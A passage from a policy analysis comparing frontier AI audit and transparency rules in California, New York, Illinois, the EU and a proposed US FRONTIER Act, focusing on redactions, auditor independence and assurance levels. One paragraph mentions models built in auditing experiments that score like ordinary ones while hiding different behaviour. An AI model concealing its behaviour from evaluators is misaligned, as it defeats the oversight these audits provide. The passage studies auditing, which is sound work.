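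The three state laws share most of their definitions. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. They deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An auditor checking compliance with these laws would have little reason to look at discrimination, or at chatbots that harm individual users in separate incidents.

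### California and New York

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", their own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, and a report on each new model must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Neither duty obliges the developer to hire outside evaluators. When xAI answered the 2025 safety index, it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities. A company in that position could probably comply by disclosing that it had commissioned none.

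The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could limit some redactions, because a company can mislead readers by removing a qualification and leaving the claim it qualified.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have required a yearly independent audit and had companies publish the report with redactions. It would also have let two state bodies see companies' unredacted safety protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced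 the earlier text with one close to California's, which includes neither the audit nor the access to unredacted protocols. A new state office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, but it's doubtful that this would let it bring back a compulsory audit.

California and New York have almost identical redaction clauses. A company may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the removed information for five years. But neither clause requires anyone to check that a redaction was necessary, or gives anyone a right to see the full version. Either state's attorney general could presumably demand the full version in a lawsuit, but would first need some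 reason to suspect a problem.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

With SB 315, enacted in July 2026, Illinois became the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must examine both the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls.

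The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result.

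These independence rules cover less than those in the EU's Digital Services Act. They don't expressly stop an auditor from selling the company other services, and they don't stop the company from replacing a critical auditor. They also leave "financial interest" undefined, so it's unclear whether free use of a company's models would count. But the audit report must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest, which would probably include an evaluator's talks about a job with the company.

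The auditor has to report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the company commits in its framework to testing for biological risks once a year, the auditor checks that it did, but has no clear duty to judge whether annual testing is enough. A compliance audit might have missed the flaws that METR found in Anthropic's employee survey, since a company can follow its procedures exactly and still reason badly.

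Auditors must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes under the Act. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or the use of models, although an auditor could argue that it implies some of this. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions can protect secrets, but they can also make it harder to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which the Act requires. Under those standards, auditors normally keep working papers so that a reviewer can later see how they reached their conclusions.

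In Illinois, the company must publish a summary of the auditor's report and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it. The permitted grounds for redaction are the same as in California and New York. The company makes the redactions, and the auditor has no stated right to object in public. A strict confidentiality agreement might prevent the auditor from telling readers that a redaction hid an important finding.

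Under the Act, state officials get the same redacted report as everyone else. They can also request access to the report, but again only "with redactions". The Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have one sometimes, but it doesn't give officials a clear way to get one. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years, but this would help an investigator only if a court or another law gave them access.

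The penalties are modest relative to company revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. These are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which has revenue of $500 million. They are a smaller share for the frontier companies that have attracted the most outside scrutiny, which are far larger.

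### The EU's code and its own inspectors

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies that sign it a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk". According to Technology's Legal Edge, the final version made independent external evaluation mandatory for signatories, though drafters had discussed dropping it.

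*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, summarises two exemptions from external evaluation. A company needs no external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which calls for some caution because researchers running auditing experiments have built models that perform like ordinary ones while hiding quite different behaviour. The second is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

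Under the code, companies give the Commission's AI Office full versions of their frameworks and model reports. They publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. European regulators can therefore see more than officials in Illinois, but the public may see less.

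Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission may also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through a programming interface or to the source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers how the Commission selects those experts and protects confidential information (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and a time limit, and may set minimum speeds so that a company can't obstruct a test with a slow connection (European Commission regulation 2026/1755).

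The law firm CMS noted that access under the draft regulation could extend to model weights and the computers that host the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on a provision that would let the Commission stop companies from tracking its evaluations by making them disable logging. This would address a weakness of secure rooms and company laptops, which usually let the company see what its evaluators are testing.

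The Commission appoints the experts, so this is the only arrangement among these texts in which the company has no part in choosing who examines it. In this it resembles the reform in Gujarat. But the Commission may investigate and does not have to do so every year, so the arrangement's value will depend on how often the Commission uses this power.

### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

Six members of the US House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would create two different checks (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

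The bill would require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These thresholds would cover companies that spend heavily before they earn much. The auditor would have wider access than in Illinois, because the bill lists records, staff and systems as well as materials.

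Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers. They would judge whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally, and would report at least every six months.

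Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea, compares this kind of verification to a crash test in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The analogy is a little too favourable to the bill, because a crash test measures what happens to a car, while much of a verifier's work would concern policies and management. The bill also defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle whether safeguards achieve this, and two honest verifiers might disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

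Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence. This suits a field that changes every few months, but the system's quality would depend heavily on the official who grants the licences.

Several provisions address problems seen in voluntary reviews:

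- The verifier sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously, so the company can't have the official copy softened after reading it.
- The report must describe any material limits on the verifier's access.
- The company has 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
- If new information makes an earlier favourable finding invalid, the verifier must issue a supplemental report within seven days.
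- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings.

The last of these powers could work like the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, but only if the Under Secretary used it regularly, because auditors have less to fear from a power that officials use only after a disaster.

A verifier can also lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company failed to act. This resembles Bova and colleagues' advice to reward private regulators unless they miss something. The rule may encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make reports longer and the serious warnings harder to find. The bill weakens another incentive to be careful by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only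 over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would have kept more of that incentive.

Companies would still choose their verifiers from those with licences. Licensing could exclude the worst verifiers, but companies could look for the most lenient of the rest.

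### Reading the American redaction clauses together

| Point | California and New York | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same | The same | The same |
| Other grounds | Compliance with other laws | Compliance with other laws | Compliance with other laws; risk-prevention mechanisms | Risk-prevention mechanisms; private personal information |
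| Public explanation | Character and justification, as far as the reason allows | The same | Character and justification | Character and justification |
| How long the company keeps the full version | Five years | While a model is in use, plus five years | While a model is in use, plus five years | Five years |
| Officials with a clear right to the full version | None named | None named | The Under Secretary, though the wording conflicts | The Under Secretary and the US attorney general |

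Two clauses of the FRONTIER Act conflict, probably because of a drafting mistake. One gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the compliance audit and allows access on request only to a redacted version. The other requires a company that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted copy. Congress could fix this by changing a few words, and Illinois could adopt the same fix.

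A bigger concern is the bill's additional ground for redaction, a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Some protection makes sense, because an attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can often get round it. But safety audits examine these same mechanisms, so a company could use this ground to remove most of a report on whether its monitoring works, including parts that would not help an attacker. Limiting the ground to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard would be safer.

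The bill allows redactions to verifiers' reports "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and sets up a way to challenge them. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review of a redaction that seems too broad. Neither the verifier nor the public can request one, although the verifier is most likely to know that a redaction is misleading. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report privately. None of the state laws has anything similar.

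All the American texts require some explanation of redactions, which is better than allowing a report to omit material without marking the gap. But none requires a judgement on whether the conclusions depend on the missing material, which METR has included in its redaction statements. Without one, "We removed trade secrets about training" could describe an irrelevant number or the main evidence for a finding. The auditor is the right person to write this judgement, having read both versions, and legislators could require it without revealing any secrets.

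### Four levels of assurance

Legal access also doesn't tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose:

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
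| 2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on company statements | A broader view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Few assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to test for deliberate deception | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

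METR's early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit level 1, because METR had to assume that many answers were given in good faith. The eleven weeks METR spent inside the company in 2026 came closer to level 2 in depth, but covered only the acceleration of research. Kahn reported that level 4 is meant to be strong enough to support international agreements on AI.

A company could publish an audit's level even if it redacted nearly all the evidence, which would give readers some idea of how likely the auditor was to find a problem. But deep access doesn't guarantee that an auditor will find hidden flaws, so a level 2 label would be more informative if it were published with the auditor's record of finding deliberately planted flaws. Somebody also has to check that auditors don't claim a higher level than they have earned.

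Brundage and colleagues also want strict rules on independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving from auditing to the industry or the reverse. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company prefers, and specialist groups could work together where none has all the necessary skills. In such a small field, cooling-off periods would exclude some of the few people who understand how these companies work, but they would also have prevented some of the job moves at METR that critics object to.

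The paper proposes that findings expire when their assumptions stop being true, for instance after a major model update. Illinois's yearly audits would have trouble meeting this condition, because an audit could describe a model that the company replaced months earlier. The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports fit the proposal better.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work and influence from more auditing. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on third-party assessments gives the developers' side. It treats outside assessment as a supplement to a company's own testing and doesn't cover broader auditing. Developers have some good reasons to prefer this. Each additional person with access could leak something, skilled assessors are scarce, and an outsider may spend weeks repeating a test the company has already done well.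 The forum's approach can improve particular tests, but it is a poor substitute for an audit of governance, because an assessor who answers only a narrow question about one model won't find out that managers ignored a warning about another.

### Should governments do the auditing?

Private auditors need access that companies are reluctant to give, and payment that doesn't compromise their independence. A public body with legal powers could avoid both problems. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine high-risk industries to work out when governments should do it themselves. It recommends direct public involvement where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to verify. In AI, these conditions apply to safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision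 could handle black-box tests, as well as governance and security audits, which are well established in other industries.

This division sensibly gives the most dangerous information to the fewest people, but it is less convincing for governance. Checking whether a company followed a written procedure is routine work for a professional firm. Finding out why staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, however, may require the power to compel answers. An official investigator could do that better than a contractor whom the company can replace.

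Cost is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, as nuclear safety regulators do. Governments would be competing for them with some of the world's best-paying employers.

Public auditors also need independence from politicians. The American government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers, revokes their licences and rules on disputed redactions. An administration that wanted fast AI development, or had quarrelled with a company, could influence those decisions. A fixed term for the Under Secretary, with dismissal only for misconduct, would reduce this risk. The bill does at least require the Government Accountability Office,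 which works for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body. Such a body could draw on the companies' knowledge, pay competitive salaries and revise its rules faster than a legislature. But if companies could leave when they disliked a decision, it would have the same weaknesses as Partnership on AI and other voluntary membership organisations. The regulation of American stockbrokers is a stronger model. Most stockbrokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the industry funds. A government commission supervises the authority and approves its rules.

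Brundage and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which a non-profit body would set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and the government would give final approval to the standards. This would be cheaper than having officials audit every developer. It would also give a regulator somewhere to send complaints about an auditor, which the Illinois law does not.

### Two tools from accounting

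That proposal is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors sometimes criticise a firm's quality controls, such as how it trains or supervises staff. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the board leaves these criticisms out of its public report and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

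The rule applies to auditors, but legislators could adapt it to AI developers. Suppose auditors report serious defects at 90 companies, and 60 of them fix the defects in time. The public would then learn only about the other 30. A company with no published criticism would have either had no reported defect or fixed it, which would reassure readers worried about present danger. Ordinary redaction is worse for readers because they can't tell sound companies from ones that still have a defect.

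The deadline would also give companies a reason to act. In the 2022 survey of algorithm auditors, the most common unmet need was a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time. But twelve months is too long for frontier AI, because a company may release several models in a year. Software security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which seems a better starting point.

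An independent body would have to decide whether the repair worked, since a company could otherwise declare every problem solved. Some unrepaired weaknesses would be dangerous to describe in full, so the body could report that they exist and how serious they are without explaining how to exploit them.

Accountants also have a way to report on confidential systems to two audiences. In a SOC 2 examination, an auditor checks a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The detailed report describes the system, the tests and their results, and goes only to readers who understand it and have a reason to see it, such as customers under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report covers the same kind of examination for the general public, giving the auditor's opinion without the detailed tests and results.

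Under this arrangement, the auditor writes the public report as a separate document and signs its conclusion. The Illinois law instead lets the company cut passages from the auditor's only report. A separate public report can be short without having gaps, and the company can't change the auditor's opinion by removing a sentence. For AI, the restricted report could go to regulators, insurers, large customers and perhaps a parliamentary committee like the one that asked for METR's report on Anthropic.

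A short opinion is enough for a simple fact, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights. For a disputed judgement, the public report should include at least the main arguments on each side and how confident the auditor is.

Companies can decline to commission or publish a SOC 3 report, so outsiders can infer very little from its absence. A law based on this model would have to make both the public SOC 3 report and the restricted report compulsory, and require the auditor to state in the public report whether the restricted one contains any serious criticism.
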